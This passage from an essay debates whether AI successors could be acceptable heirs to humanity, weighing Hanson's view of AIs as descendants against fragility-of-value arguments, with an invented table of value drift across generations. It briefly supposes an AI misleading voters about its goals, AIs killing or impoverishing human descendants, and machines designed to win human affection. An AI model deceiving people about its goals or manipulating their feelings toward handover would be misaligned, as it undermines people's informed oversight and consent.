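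Consent is not enough, because people might vote for a machine that had misled them about its goals. They would still need to know what it cared about. Consent also doesn't tell them which changes to choose. Samuel thinks humanism has been weak here because its defenders usually try to protect humans as they are now. Her example is Pope Leo, who has written of a duty to remain "profoundly human". She objects that *Homo sapiens* has never been a fixed category. Farming reshaped our jaws, algorithms are reshaping our attention, and humans will not look the same in a thousand or a million years, whatever happens with AI.

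### Are our own descendants any closer to us?

If humans will change anyway, people who fear AI because its values will differ from ours should perhaps fear their own descendants too. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Robin Hanson argued that evolved creatures are consistently wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He thought we should extend that indulgence to future AIs.

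Some people had told Hanson that AIs are not really descendants because they have no DNA. He replied that he was using the word literally. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he said, when something causes later things to resemble it and to share its tendency to do so, those later things are its descendants. DNA is one way for this to happen, and culture is another. He thinks culture has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years.

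By this definition, if you kick some pebbles and they knock others in the same direction, these count as your descendants, though they share few features with you and friction soon ends the line. A computer virus that can alter its copies may start a longer line. A novel is a descendant of its author, as are similar novels its readers write. Because the definition is so broad, Hanson needed a way to rank descendants. He thought the ones most worth indulging inherit more of our features, most need our support, do least harm to our other descendants and seem likely to spread in a broad range of circumstances. He expected advanced AIs to do well by these standards because they are inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they can.

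Our descendants also include human children, so an AI that killed or impoverished them would do badly by Hanson's own standards. To find out whether it would, we have to ask what it wants, which brings back the question of values. His distinction between descendants and rivals is also temporary, because once built, these AIs will live alongside us and may need the same land and energy.

One reader replied that Hanson had not explained why we should care about AI descendants. Biology and tradition have taught many people to care about human descendants, and calling AIs "descendants" too does not make people feel the same way about them. This is right, but it leaves open whether the feeling is justified. If we forgive our grandchildren for changing but not machines for changing just as much, we may be partial to our own kind.

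An illustration with invented figures shows how much might depend on this. Treat our values as a list of equally important items, and suppose that each generation keeps 95 per cent of those it still shares with us and replaces the rest. After *n* generations, the proportion that remains is

0.95ⁿ.

The share of our values that survives would be 51 per cent after 13 generations and 49 per cent after 14. At 25 years per generation, our descendants would have lost more than half our values within 350 years. A machine that began with exactly half of them and never changed would then share more of our values than our descendants did.

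The result depends heavily on its assumptions. The table adds a human lineage in which 40 per cent of values never change, perhaps because they depend on slowly changing genes, and a machine lineage whose values drift as fast as people's. Each figure is the percentage of our present values that remains.

| Generations | Humans, all values drift | Humans with a fixed core | Machine, never changes | Machine that drifts |
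|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 77 | 86 | 50 | 39 |
| 14 | 49 | 69 | 50 | 24 |
| 30 | 21 | 53 | 50 | 11 |
| 50 | 8 | 45 | 50 | 4 |

With the fixed core, human descendants stay closer to us than the unchanging machine for 34 generations, or about 850 years. If more than half of human values were fixed, they would stay closer forever. If the machine drifts at the same rate as humans, it never becomes closer to us than our descendants are. It might drift much faster per year, since it or its makers could produce a new version every year.

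The machine therefore shares more of our values only because its values stay fixed while those of humans change, which is a doubtful advantage. A machine built in 1700 to preserve the values of its time might have protected slavery ever since. Bernal and Minsky, who both feared stagnation, would probably have preferred the humans, whose values can change.

The assumption that every value is equally important is also unrealistic. The half that the machine lacked might include all concern for conscious beings, while the humans might have lost customs and tastes that nobody would miss much. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thought, a machine lineage with a 50 per cent match could be nearly worthless while a human lineage with a 49 per cent match did very well.

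This reply creates a new problem, because fragility may also apply to other people. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the argument to them in his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*. Two neighbours might get along well and agree about nearly everything, except that one loves wilderness and the other cannot bear the suffering of wild animals. But if either could remake the galaxy, the other would see the result as a catastrophe, because the first might fill it with forests in which animals starve and eat each other, and the second might leave no wild animals at all.

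Anyone who rejects AI successors because of the fragility of value has to explain why most human successors would be acceptable. If tiny differences in values would ruin the future, very few people should trust anyone else with it, including their own children. But if moderate differences are tolerable, some imperfectly aligned AIs may be too.

One possible explanation is that humans have similar brains and would come to agree if they knew more and talked for longer. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition depends on something like this, but nobody has been able to test it. A simpler explanation is that no human has ever controlled everything. If the two neighbours each ran half of the galaxy, each could have much of what they wanted, although the one who worried about wild animals would still be unhappy about the other half. Sharing power makes differences between people easier to live with, and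 could do the same for differences between people and AIs.

### Does it matter how values change?

A simple count of surviving values treats every change as a loss. Suppose two countries have each kept 49 per cent of their ancestors' values. In the first, people heard from those whom the old customs had harmed, argued for generations and gradually gave those customs up. In the second, invaders killed everybody who disagreed with them and brought up the children. The percentages are the same, but most people would say that the first country had learned something and the second had been conquered.

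The values criterion can account for this difference because it allows for reflection. If the ancestors would accept the changes after hearing the reasons for them, their descendants may pass with 49 per cent of the old values, or even 8 per cent. The descendants in the second country would fail, unless the ancestors would have adopted the invaders' values anyway.

However, both humans and machines can fall on either side of this distinction. Human values have often changed because of conquest, epidemics, advertising or different birth rates between groups. Hanson's general theory describes such changes, in which practices spread because those who have them produce more imitators. A machine that began with human values and revised them in response to good arguments could be a more faithful heir than a human society shaped by such forces.

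The values that reflection starts from also matter. A paperclip maximiser might reflect carefully and honestly for a million years and still conclude that it should make paperclips, a goal with no connection to anything we care about.

It also matters who has to approve of the changes. In the illustration, as in More's theory of personal survival, the people who made each of the 14 changes might approve of it, yet the first generation might still be horrified by the last. Yudkowsky's extrapolation relies instead on the judgment of the people at the beginning. This works for a change they could come to understand through facts and arguments, but less well for one they could appreciate only after their desires were altered, as happened to the woman whom surgeons rewired to love counting grass.

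It can also be hard to tell reflection from manipulation. In *Against Against Handover*, Alexander imagines elections in which psychopaths use AI-optimised propaganda to scare a country into voting for them. The voters could give reasons for their choice, and might sincerely feel they had thought it through. One test is whether they would still accept their new opinion after learning how they came to hold it.

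People may need to apply that test to their feelings about AI itself. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* thinks anyone who now wanted to replace humans with copies of a chatbot would be crazy, but can imagine people someday describing their own copy of a later Claude model as compassionate, intelligent and poetic. Some of them might then decide that such beings should inherit the world. Their ancestors might respect this change of heart if it came from knowing the machines for many years and understanding why they behaved as they did. But if a company had designed the machines to be as lovable as possible, the same feelings would mainly be evidence that the design had worked.
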